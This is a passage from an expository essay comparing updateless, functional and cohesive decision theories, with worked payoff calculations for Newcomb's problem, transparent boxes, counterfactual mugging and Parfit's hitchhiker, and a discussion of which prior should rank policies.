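The flaw in UDT1 can also appear when one map is better than all the others. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. She gets nothing if her choice differs from the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way. The best policy is to take $20 whatever the coin shows. UDT1.1 always finds this policy, but a UDT1 agent may take $10. Suppose she gives probability *q* to her taking $10 after the other result, and thinks her choice now has no bearing on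 this. Taking $10 is then worth 10*q* and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so she takes $10 if *q* is above 2/3. If she thinks the same way after either result, she will take $10 in both cases, as she thought likely.

The revision makes the theory much harder to apply. If an input consists of ten yes-or-no facts and there are two possible outputs, UDT1 compares only the two outputs for the input it receives, while UDT1.1 must compare 2¹⁰²⁴ maps from inputs to outputs, a number with 309 digits. Dai had said that he described his first version as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and that a real agent would need something cleverer.

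Dai also thought the fix was straightforward only if all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. Agents with different code might break ties differently, and agents with different preferences might disagree about which map is best. He suspected that reasoning about logical connections between agents would never be enough to produce a fair outcome in such cases, and that one might have to specify a fair way of merging preferences.

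UDT1.1 is the version to compare with cohesive decision theory, since Meacham also ranks whole strategies and uses a formula of the same form. M(*f*, E) takes the place of his initial credences, and U(E) that of his initial utilities. But Meacham's comprehensive strategies assign acts to decision problems, which already contain the agent's current credences and utilities, whereas Dai's maps assign outputs to the raw string of memories and sensory data.

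Meacham's formula implies that a cohesive agent would also take the $20 whatever the coin showed. The case of the two copies is less clear. The cohesive agent has to suppose that she follows a certain strategy, and whether this helps her depends on whether she also supposes that her copy follows it.

### Commitments, threats and blackmail

The wiki entry's main argument for UDT concerns what it calls dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent would commit to early and what she later chooses. For example, someone might go to bed planning to get up early, then keep hitting the snooze button. Causal and evidential agents have the same kind of conflict in counterfactual mugging. A UDT agent, like a cohesive one, acts as if she had already made the commitment.

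According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, consistency matters for building safe AI because an inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky. This is a reason to design consistent agents, but it does not show that someone who already knows the coin landed tails, and who cannot rewrite herself, ought to pay Omega.

Threats are a more everyday example. Alice says that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only make Alice worse off, so if she is a causal agent, she lets the theft go, and if Bob can foresee this, the threat won't deter him. Game theorists usually rule out solutions in which a threat deters someone even though the person who made it would have no reason to carry it out when the time came, but UDT allows them.

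Suppose the theft costs Alice $100 and retaliating costs her another $500. Bob will certainly steal from her if she is someone who lets things go, but has only a 1% chance of stealing if she is someone who retaliates. A policy of letting thefts go has an expected cost of $100, while a policy of retaliating has an expected cost of 0.01 × $600 = $6. So if Bob does steal from her, Alice should still retaliate. But if Bob were equally likely to steal either way, a policy of retaliating would only add to her losses.

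Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which Stormy can blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. Donald could refuse to pay and expose her as a blackmailer, but this would reveal his secret and hurt them both, so he is better off paying. Stormy knows this and blackmails him. She would have left him alone if she had known that he was irrational enough to expose her anyway. Schwarz presents this as a standard example of how it can be better to be irrational. A defender of UDT would deny that exposing her is irrational, because it is part of the policy that keeps blackmailers away.

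### Functional decision theory

The closest relative of UDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, both will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. Dai's agent reasons in much the same way about subroutines that match S. Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham, Dai, Gauthier and others as having explored similar ideas. UDT and functional decision theory differ in how the agent works out what depends on her output. *Updateless Decision Theory*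 quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse functional decision theory's use of causal-style graphs for this and hopes to use conditional probabilities over logical facts instead.

### How its proponents rate it now

Dai has become much less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He thinks MIRI may have been wrong to present functional decision theory, which he regards as its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals a set of new problems. He lists seven, and as far as he knows nobody has definitively solved any of them.

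One of the seven concerns selfish preferences. Most people care about themselves in particular, and would rather get $10 themselves than have an exact copy get it. Dai's utility function takes only the histories of programs as input, so it cannot represent the thought "this one is me". He therefore thinks UDT avoids the problem by assuming the agent has no such preferences, although humans seem to have them.

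In another case, people pair up at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Most of them follow UDT or timeless decision theory, a few are causal agents, and nobody can tell who is who. The causal agents do better. With the payoffs from the twin case, and one causal agent in every ten opponents, a UDT agent who cooperates can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. A causal agent defects and can expect 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. The UDT agents can't do better by all defecting, since each would then get only $1,000. Dai leaves open what this implies, but the result makes it harder to defend UDT solely on the grounds that its followers end up richer.

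He also points out that a UDT agent can study her own source code as a string of symbols, and so can treat her connection to other agents as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans can't study themselves this way, and it isn't clear how they should reason about who thinks like them. Dai says he mostly stopped working on decision theory before these problems were solved and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works.

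Abram Demski, who has written about UDT on LessWrong for years, is more favourable. He continued to develop variants of it in posts such as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and *Geometric UDT* (2025). He strongly believes that people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something, though he does not claim that it is the perfect decision theory.

Demski argues that we should judge a decision procedure by how well it does on average when put into a problem. In the transparent Newcomb problem, this means counting what happens to the agent whichever way the boxes turn out, instead of starting after she has seen them. UDT does best by this standard, provided that the agent's beliefs when she chooses match what the problem would actually produce.

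He adds that this success has a drawback. Causal and evidential theory can advise an agent based on her current state of mind (plus some causal information, in the causal case). UDT also needs a prior to rank the policies, and the problem description does not supply one. Demski thinks one of the main philosophical questions facing supporters of UDT is what this prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

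## What each theory recommends in the four cases

In the four prediction cases, Omega's coin is fair and the other predictors are right 99% of the time. If the agent's prior agrees with this, we can calculate what each policy is worth to her. Meacham gives a verdict on the transparent boxes without any figures, and Dai's first post works through only counterfactual mugging, so we derive most of the verdicts and figures below from their definitions and the payoffs already given.

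An agent with no evidence would think it very unlikely that she will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, but this doesn't affect the ranking of her policies for Newcomb's problem. If she thinks the chance is one in a billion, every difference in expected utility between two policies shrinks by a factor of a billion, but the better policy is still better. We can therefore calculate as if she were certain to face the case, provided that her policy for it affects neither her chance of facing it nor the rest of her life.

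### Newcomb's problem

An evidential cohesive agent calculates the same expected values here as an updating evidential agent, because she learns nothing about the contents of box B before choosing. The strategy of taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and the strategy of taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so she should take one box.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff even when the predictor is less accurate. With the 75% accurate predictor in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

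For UDT, we can write the problem as a program in Dai's style. The program runs the predictor, which takes the code of S and the input X and returns a guess at S's output. If the guess is "one box", the program fills box B. Either way, it then calls S with X and pays out. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition gives the guess a 99% probability of being right, whichever output she considers. The expected payoff is again $990,000 for "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes", so S returns "one box".

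An agent who has reasoned this way knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why, under functional decision theory, she still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, and their explanation also works for UDT. To consider taking both boxes, she must suppose that her algorithm returns "both boxes", and on that supposition the predictor has probably left box B empty. She is confident that the box is full only because her algorithm returns "one box", so she can't keep that confidence while supposing that the algorithm returns something else.

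Evidential agents have a different problem with self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if an updating evidential agent is already certain that she will take both boxes, she can't condition on taking only one, because she gives that act probability 0. She therefore takes both, as she expected. An evidential cohesive agent is less likely to have this problem, since someone with no evidence has no grounds for being certain how she will act in Newcomb's problem. But a comprehensive strategy also covers infinitely many other decision problems, so it may well have probability 0. To avoid this, the figures here are calculated by conditioning only on the part of the strategy that concerns the case at hand.

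### Two versions of the transparent boxes

With transparent boxes, the best policy depends on what exactly the predictor tries to predict. In the version from Yudkowsky and Soares, she considers only what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full. In the version that Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper, she simply predicts whether the agent will take one box or both. It is also useful to add a version of our own, in which she considers only what the agent would do if she saw box B empty. The table shows what each policy is worth if the predictor is 99% accurate:

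| Policy | Predictor considers a full box | Meacham's version | Predictor considers an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | Not allowed | $990,990 |
| Both whatever she sees | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, she should take one box if she sees it full and both if she sees it empty. In 99 cases out of 100, the predictor correctly predicts that she would leave the $1,000 and fills box B, so she collects $1,000,000. In the remaining case, it errs and she sees an empty box. Her choice then doesn't affect the prediction, so she might as well take the $1,000. This adds 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 to the $990,000 she would expect from taking one box whatever she saw.

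In Meacham's version, the agent's act may depend on what is in box B, which in turn depends on the predicted act. Suppose the agent would take one box if she saw box B full and both if she saw it empty. Either prediction would then come true, so the predictor can choose which one to make. Meacham stipulates in a footnote that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. An agent with this policy therefore gets $1,000, and the best policy is to take one box whatever she sees.

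An evidential cohesive agent in Meacham's version who sees that box B is empty should therefore still take only box B, give up the $1,000 and get nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, this happens one time in a hundred. With a perfect predictor it never happens, but her strategy still prescribes taking only box B if she sees that it is empty.

This apparently serious flaw in the theory comes from the predictor being stingy. If she is instead generous, she means to fill the box whenever either prediction would come true. If she also errs one time in a hundred, taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty is again worth $990,010, and an agent who sees an empty box should take the $1,000. The formula is the same throughout, but the wording of the case can change which conduct the predictor rewards. In the last column of the table, she considers only what the agent would do on seeing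 an empty box. The best policy is then to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The agent nearly always sees a full box and leaves with $1,001,000.

UDT1.1 recommends the same policy as evidential cohesive theory in every version, because it compares the same four policies using the same figures. UDT1 is less reliable in Meacham's version. Suppose an agent who follows UDT1 expects to take both boxes whatever she sees, which is worth $11,000. When she sees a full box, she asks what would happen if she changed only her response to full boxes. She would then take one box if it is full and both if it is empty, and the stingy predictor would leave her with $1,000. If she changed only her response to empty boxes, she would have the policy that Meacham doesn't allow. She finds no improvement and goes on taking both. UDT1.1 avoids this problem because it can change both responses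 at once.

### Counterfactual mugging

Before the coin toss, the strategy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as Nesov calculated, and the strategy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An evidential cohesive agent should therefore pay, even though she knows the coin has landed on the side where Omega asks for $100, because she still ranks the strategies by her ur-prior. An ur-prior that gave the coin different odds would give paying a different expected value.

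This verdict depends on what it means to follow a strategy. In Meacham's formula, *CS* is the proposition that the agent will act in accordance with the strategy. If the coin lands on the winning side, Omega doesn't ask her for money, so her actions accord with both the paying strategy and the refusing strategy. Taken literally, the proposition that she follows the paying strategy rules out only worlds in which Omega asks her and she refuses.

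To see what difference this makes, suppose she initially gives equal credence to four possibilities:

| Coin | What she would do if asked | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Losing side | Pay | −$100 |
| Losing side | Refuse | $0 |
| Winning side | Pay | $10,000 |
| Winning side | Refuse | $0 |

On the literal reading, conditioning on the paying strategy removes only the second row and leaves an average of $3,300. Conditioning on the refusing strategy removes only the first row and leaves an average of about $3,333, so she should refuse. To get the $4,950, we have to take *CS* as a claim about what she would do in every decision problem, including those she never faces. Conditioning on paying then removes both rows in which she would refuse. Meacham does not discuss this, but the broader reading fits his idea that a cohesive agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, since a promise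 to pay if asked would bind her however the coin lands. All the evidential cohesive figures in this section use the broader reading.

The same difficulty does not arise for Dai, whose agent supposes that S returns a certain output for a certain input. This is a fact about the algorithm, and it holds whether or not anything ever calls S with that input. His program for the case, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, makes heads the losing side and starts the agent off with $100. It then does one of two things:

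- If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls to zero. Otherwise it stays at $100.
- If the coin lands tails, the program does not call S directly. It runs a subroutine that predicts what S would return for "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", the balance rises to $10,100. Otherwise it stays at $100.

The agent's utility is her final balance, and she gives each side of the coin a weight of one half. If Omega never makes a mistake, returning "give $100" is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. Refusing leaves her with $100 whichever way the coin lands. The difference is again $4,950, so S should return "give $100".

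When S receives the input "heads", an updating agent would give the tails run probability 0. Dai's agent keeps that run in the sum, because the prediction in that run depends on what S returns for "heads". UDT1 is enough here because the program only calls S with one input, so UDT1.1 gives the same answer.

Dai doesn't write out the prediction subroutine, but he says that the agent must look inside it and try to work out how accurate it is. She should pay if doing so raises the probability of the favourable prediction enough. With his figures, the break-even increase is one percentage point, because paying costs her 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average and each percentage point is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50. If Omega is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, she should pay whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%. At 99% accuracy, the expected value of paying is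 $4,900 and that of refusing is $50, excluding the starting balance. But if her mathematical intuition found no connection between her output and the prediction, UDT would recommend refusing, however accurate Omega really was.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Being left in the desert counts as $0 and being rescued as $1,000,000. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets a lift 99% of the time, so her policy is worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010. A traveller whose policy is to refuse gets a lift only if the driver misreads her, so her policy is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Evidential cohesive theory and UDT therefore both recommend paying when she reaches town. They would do so for any driver who detects lies with an accuracy above about 50.03%.

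Both figures are $1,000 lower than those for the matching policies in the first column of the table of transparent boxes. Leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box, worth $990,010, corresponds to paying the driver, worth $989,010. Taking both boxes whatever she sees, worth $11,000, corresponds to refusing to pay, worth $10,000. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two cases have the same structure. The only difference is that the transparent boxes come with a free $1,000, which the agent can take even if box B is empty. The hitchhiker has no choice to make if the driver leaves her behind, so her case doesn't raise the puzzle about whether to take an empty box.

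### Two readings of causal cohesive theory

The causal version of cohesive theory is harder to apply. The agent has to image her ur-prior on the proposition that she follows a certain strategy, and Meacham does not say how to find the nearest world when she supposes a whole strategy instead of a single act. The two natural ways to do this can lead to different advice.

On one reading, following a strategy just means performing each act it assigns when the time comes. The nearest world is then the same as the original until the agent acts. The predictor has already made her prediction by then, so imaging holds the prediction fixed.

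Taking both boxes then adds $1,000 whether box B is full or empty, so she should take both in the opaque case and every version of the transparent one. In counterfactual mugging, paying costs her $50 on average and doesn't change her chance of a reward. In the desert case, paying costs her $1,000 if the driver has rescued her and doesn't make a rescue more likely.

Causal cohesive theory therefore agrees with ordinary causal theory in all four cases if imaging holds the prediction fixed. The agent gains nothing by ignoring what she has learned. She refuses to pay Omega because she thinks her conduct cannot affect the prediction, and she would think this even if she did not know how the coin had landed. The two theories still differ in Satan's Apple, where the outcome depends on the combined effect of Eve's own acts.

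A commenter under *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* makes a similar complaint about updateless theories. People use such theories largely to deal with agents who know how one reasons and act on predictions of what one will do. The commenter therefore thinks it isn't very useful to imagine changing one's own algorithm while holding the rest of the world fixed.

Meacham describes the theory as recommending what the agent would have bound herself to do if she had been able to, which suggests another reading. On this reading, supposing that she follows a strategy means supposing that she committed herself to it earlier. The nearest world may then differ from the original from the moment of the commitment onwards. If the predictor examines her after that moment, the commitment causes the prediction, and causal cohesive theory gives the same figures and advice as the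 evidential version.

This works well for the hitchhiker. The driver reads the traveller's face in the desert, so a commitment from early in the traveller's life would already be in place, and she should pay. She should also pay Omega if it studies her at some point in her life. In Newcomb's problem, however, we aren't told when the predictor made her prediction.

### A prediction made before birth

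If the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, as in Meacham's example, causal cohesive theory recommends taking both boxes, because a causal agent then has no reason to bind herself to taking one. The same goes for the other cases. If Omega had predicted before the agent's birth whether she would pay, the theory would recommend refusing, even though the odds and payoffs are unchanged.

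Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks at the agent's DNA at birth. If we ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to at any time after her birth, causal theory still recommends two-boxing. One could imagine her changing her own genes before birth to make herself a one-boxer, and causal theory would then recommend taking one box. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking policies evidentially, which they note is equivalent to ranking them causally from a point early enough that the agent's policy causes everything that depends on it.

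A defender of the causal version could adopt the rule of always placing the imagined commitment before anything the predictor might examine. This would give her the evidential verdict in all four cases, no matter when the prediction is made. But the rule seems to have a problem that none of these papers mention. If a commitment to one-boxing can change the genes an agent is born with, a commitment not to smoke could presumably do the same. In the case where a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, that commitment would remove the gene and so prevent the cancer. Causal cohesive theory would then recommend not smoking, the verdict that people adopt causal theory to avoid. The defender could reply that a commitment not to smoke would work through willpower and leave the gene unchanged, but she would then have to explain why a commitment to one-boxing can work through the agent's genes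 when a commitment not to smoke cannot.

The predictor's method also matters. Cooper and colleagues discuss the possibility that she simulates the agent, so that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If the agent is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, the expected value of one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even under ordinary causal decision theory.

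The same argument extends to a predictor who is 75% accurate. This predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. Some philosophers argue that the agent should then be one-quarter confident that she is the simulation, and others argue for one third. She should take one box either way, since doing so raises the expected payoff by $249,250 if the probability is one quarter and by about $332,667 if it is one third.

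A simulation might also help the causal cohesive agent even if she made no earlier commitment. A comprehensive strategy assigns acts to decision problems, and a perfect simulation of her would have the same credences, utilities and apparent options. If the simulation counts as the same agent, then "the agent follows the strategy" covers what the simulation does, and imaging on a strategy of one-boxing also changes the prediction. Meacham's definitions leave open whether the simulation counts as the same agent.

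### The verdicts side by side

The table below gives each theory's advice and the average amount its followers receive. It uses the stated accuracy of 99%, except in counterfactual mugging, where Omega always predicts correctly. It also assumes that the agent is sure she is not a simulation, and that a UDT agent's mathematical intuition correctly links her output to the prediction.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent, predictor considers a full box | Transparent, Meacham's version | Counterfactual mugging | Hitchhiker |
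|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating evidential | One box: $990,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Refuse: $0 | Refuse: $10,000 |
| Updating causal | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Refuse: $0 | Refuse: $10,000 |
| Evidential cohesive | One box: $990,000 | One if full, both if empty: $990,010 | One whatever she sees: $990,000 | Pay: $4,950 | Pay: $989,010 |
| UDT1.1 | One box: $990,000 | One if full, both if empty: $990,010 | One whatever she sees: $990,000 | Pay: $4,950 | Pay: $989,010 |
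| Causal cohesive, commitment comes before prediction | One box: $990,000 | One if full, both if empty: $990,010 | One whatever she sees: $990,000 | Pay: $4,950 | Pay: $989,010 |
| Causal cohesive, prediction fixed or made before commitment | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Refuse: $0 | Refuse: $10,000 |

Evidential cohesive theory and UDT1.1 make the same recommendations in these cases. The evidential and causal versions of cohesive theory disagree much more. Isaacs and Levinstein write that cohesive theory agrees with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem. This is true of the evidential version, but it is true of the causal version only if the agent commits before the prediction, as she does when they imagine her binding herself at the beginning of her life.

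### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Readers are likely to compare the dollar amounts in the table. Gibbard and Harper, as Meacham quotes them, imagine someone asking a causal theorist, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The implied argument is that if we expect one theory's followers to end up richer than another's, we have some reason to prefer the first theory. In the opaque Newcomb problem, this argument favours evidential over causal theory.

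The argument that we should prefer the theory whose followers end up richer does not always favour evidential theory, as the transparent boxes and the baseball bets show. Meacham thinks we could conclude either that we should ignore how rich a theory's followers become or that we should be unhappy with both orthodox theories. He says his cohesive rules escape the argument, and he counts this in their favour.

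Causal theorists reply that we learn nothing about what is rational from a predictor who rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can always invent a case that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor might give money only to people who always choose the alphabetically first option. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what she predicts the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. Anybody who predictably takes one box gets the money, whatever theory they follow. According to Schwarz's summary in *On Functional Decision Theory*, their view is that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

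This defence also works for counterfactual mugging and the hitchhiker, where anyone who would pay gets the benefit. It is less convincing when the predictor examines DNA. If she looks for a gene that people who take one box tend to have, she is rewarding the gene, and someone who takes one box but lacks the gene gets nothing.

Meacham's claim that cohesive rules escape the argument holds for the evidential version in all four cases. This version ranks policies by their average payoff, so its followers receive the largest average payoff that any policy could give them. The result is weaker than it sounds, because we chose an ur-prior that matches the descriptions of the cases.

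For the causal version, Meacham's own example counts against the claim. He uses the prediction made before birth to show that the argument still counts against causal theory even if agents can bind themselves. A causal cohesive agent also takes both boxes in that case, so she ends up just as poor. The causal version escapes the argument only when the agent's commitment comes early enough to influence the prediction. Meacham must have known that his two versions can differ, because he says only of the evidential version that it recommends taking one transparent box.

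Meacham says in another footnote that the argument has force against a theory only if its followers can expect ahead of time that they will generally end up richer by choosing one act, yet choose a different act when the time comes. A causal cohesive agent might reply that she never expected to be richer for taking one box, because when she supposes causally that she takes one box, the prediction stays the same and she is $1,000 poorer. But an ordinary causal agent facing the same predictor could say the same thing, so this defense would also excuse her theory, and Meacham does count her poverty against it.

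Meacham's footnote addresses a case that might be a problem for evidential agents who can bind themselves. Suppose an agent's initial credences reflect the fact that the predictor has left the box empty. She expects $1,000 from taking both boxes and nothing from taking one, so she binds herself to take both and gets $1,000, as a causal agent would. Meacham replies that the argument has no force here, because she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. If her credences are accurate, she is right about this.

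Someone might try to revive the objection by using objective chances instead of the agent's own expectations. Suppose the predictor uses a process with a 99.9% chance of success. Calculated from the chances, a committed one-boxer's expected payoff is much higher than this agent's. Meacham answers that if she doesn't know the chances, the objection merely exploits her ignorance. If she does know them, her credences should match them, and it is no surprise that an agent whose credences ignore known chances does badly.

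An evidential cohesive agent with the same initial credences would also take both boxes and receive $1,000. She could give Meacham's reply too, but the case shows that even the evidential version recommends one-boxing only if the agent's ur-prior leaves open what is in the box.

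## Which prior ranks the policies

The calculations so far assume that the agent's initial credences are her ur-prior, and that her ur-prior matches the description of each case. Meacham prefers to read "initial credences" this way, but he mentions two other readings, and whether the agent should pay Omega may depend on which reading is used. UDT raises a similar question, because somebody has to write the agent's prior into her algorithm.

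### Three readings of "initial credences"

On the first reading, the initial credences are the first ones the agent had. Meacham finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last. Her first credences may also contain information. In his footnote, an agent starts out believing that box B is empty and therefore takes both boxes.

This makes a difference only if she is very sure of it. Suppose she initially has credence *e* that box B is empty whatever she would choose, and otherwise expects a 99% accurate predictor to have filled it in the usual way. One-boxing is then worth (1 − *e*) × $990,000, and two-boxing is worth *e* × $1,000 + (1 − *e*) × $11,000. So she should take both boxes only if *e* is above about 0.999.

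On the second reading, the initial credences are the ur-prior, which the agent need never have held. An agent with no evidence has no reason to think that a particular box is empty, so this reading seems to rule out the footnote's case.

On the third reading, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, the initial credences are those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This makes cohesive theory a kind of "ideal observer theory" of prudence. The initial utilities could also come from this subject. Meacham doesn't say how much the subject's situation includes. If she starts with no evidence, her credences are presumably the ur-prior. If she starts with the agent's initial information, the third reading may be closer to the first.

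### Averaging over possible priors

An agent may not know what her initial credences were. Meacham's second formula for ranking strategies allows for this:

CoEU₂(*CS*) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(*w* : *CS*) × u(*w*)]

Each icᵢ is a credence function that the agent thinks she might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she did. The sum in brackets, taken over all worlds *w*, is the strategy's expected utility according to that function. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighting each by cr(icᵢ).

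The first formula uses her actual initial credences, whether or not she knows them. The second uses her current opinion about them, so it can give a different ranking after she learns something about her past. It also uses her current utilities instead of her initial ones. Meacham describes, for another purpose, an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. After her values change, she should keep promoting happiness according to the first formula, but collect money according to the second.

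### Weights that somebody wrote

If a UDT agent cares about each world program separately, the weights she gives the programs act as a prior. But in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, these weights are part of the preferences that a programmer writes into the agent's algorithm. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, each side of the coin gets a weight of one half because he wrote it that way.

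Nothing in the definition requires the programmer to be ignorant when he chooses the weights. A comment under the post suggests that an AI should simply do what its creator would want. The creator would imagine having enough time and computing power to write a giant table with the best output for every input, and the AI would return the entry for the input it receives. The AI would pay Omega, because a table that says "pay" had the highest expected utility for the creator when he wrote the code. The prior here consists of the creator's credences on that day, including everything he had learned by then. (Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.)

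### A coin that separates the readings

Counterfactual mugging shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Let *r* be the prior probability of the losing side. If Omega never makes a mistake, paying is worth

(1 − *r*) × $10,000 − *r* × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100 × *r*

Refusing is worth $0, so the agent should pay only if *r* is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. At even odds, paying is worth $4,950. When *r* is 0.995, it is worth −$49.50.

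Now suppose the ur-prior gives even odds, but a programmer builds an agent whose prior for the losing side is 0.995. Under UDT, the agent refuses to pay. Under cohesive decision theory, she also refuses if we take her initial credences to be the first ones she had, but she pays if we take them to be her ur-prior. By the time Omega asks for the money, she is certain that the coin has landed on the losing side, so her current beliefs about the coin are the same whichever prior we use.

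The source of the 0.995 matters. Suppose the programmer knew the coin was fair but glimpsed it after it landed, which left him 99.5% sure it was on the losing side. The agent he builds then refuses to pay because of evidence about how the coin landed, the kind of evidence UDT is supposed to ignore. If he had given her even odds and she had glimpsed the coin herself, with the same evidence, she would have paid. UDT keeps evidence out of the ranking only if it reaches the agent after someone has written her prior.

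Suppose instead that the programmer had learned before the toss that the coin was weighted to land on the losing side 99.5% of the time. An agent who starts with an ur-prior and learns the same thing before the toss should also refuse. Her policy for weighted coins matters only when the coin is weighted, and paying then loses $49.50 on average. This assumes that Omega predicts what she would do knowing about the weighting. So a programmer's knowledge need not distort the agent's choice if the agent could have used that knowledge in choosing her policy.

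Meacham's second formula can give an answer in between. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to have started with a prior of 0.5 or 0.995, paying is worth the average of $4,950 and −$49.50, which is $2,450.25. She should refuse only if she is more than about 99% sure that she started with 0.995.

### Whether a prior can be free of evidence

The prior of an agent with no evidence can be the right one only if such a prior exists. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai questions whether it does. A prior that comes before all observation should represent total ignorance, but he sees no way to specify one without including some information.

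His example is the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of a universal computer fed with random bits. It gives more weight to histories that shorter programs can produce. But different universal computers give different weights. Anyone who examined the distribution could work out which computer was used to define it, so the distribution already contains that information. Dai argues that even if evolution has put a useful prior into our genes, we can trust it only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then we have to ask what prior evolution started with.

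Dai considers four accounts of what the weights on possible worlds mean. They might be beliefs about which world is real or, if all of them are real, about which one we are in. They might also measure how real each world is, or how much we care about it. He leans towards the last account because it tolerates arbitrariness best, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this account, the agent with a prior of 0.995 cares 199 times as much about the worlds where the coin lands on the losing side, and she isn't wrong about the coin.

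A commenter objects that if the weights are up to us, we might as well adopt a wishful prior and care only about the worlds where everything goes our way. A reply in the same thread is that we don't have such preferences. Most people wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets even if someone proved to them that all possible worlds are real, which suggests that they already care about more than the lucky worlds. This answers the objection that we could choose our prior to suit ourselves, but it gives no reason to criticise someone who does care only about the lucky worlds.

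Ur-priors also have a use outside decision theory. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham examines the rule that a person's credences should always equal her ur-prior conditional on her total evidence. The usual Bayesian rule starts from her previous credences instead. If she makes a mistake when updating on one piece of evidence, she carries it into her next update under the usual rule, but corrects it if she goes back to her ur-prior.

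Meacham lists several ways to interpret the ur-prior in this rule, and one is that it might represent the agent's evidential standards. These specify what she should believe given any body of evidence, so they don't require a time when she had no evidence. He finds a version of this idea especially promising. It could also help cohesive theory, because an agent can have standards for judging evidence about coins even if nobody has ever been totally ignorant.

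However, cohesive theory needs more from an ur-prior than the updating rule does. What an agent should believe now depends only on her ur-prior conditional on what she has learned. Two ur-priors that give the losing side 0.5 and 0.995 lead to the same beliefs about the coin once she knows how it landed. But she has to choose between them to decide whether to pay Omega, because that decision depends on how much weight she gives a possibility that her evidence has ruled out.

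### Whether everyone has the same one

Objective Bayesians hold that there is only one correct ur-prior. On that view, two people with the same utilities, options and evidence should respond to Omega in the same way. Subjective Bayesians hold that different agents can have different ur-priors, so one person may be required to pay and the other to refuse, even if neither has made a mistake. An extreme subjective Bayesian who requires only that credences obey the laws of probability couldn't even rule out an ur-prior that assigns a probability close to 1 to box B being empty.

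In the footnote, Meacham also sketches an extension of cohesive theory that depends on something like the objective view. It ranks plans that assign a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, so that different people can coordinate. With a single objective ur-prior, he doesn't have to decide whose prior should rank the plans. But an agent may not know what the objective ur-prior is, so he has her average over the candidates, as in his second formula.

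### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can only give weight to possibilities it includes. *Probabilities are not the right concept* takes an example from Dai, in which a trustworthy alien civilisation tells us it has a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer program can do in general. If our prior includes only worlds that a program could generate, we have to give the aliens' claim a probability of zero, however honest they have been. UDT doesn't strictly have this problem, because Dai says he speaks of programs only for simplicity and the theory also covers worlds that no program can generate. But an agent would have the problem if its designer took the simple version literally.

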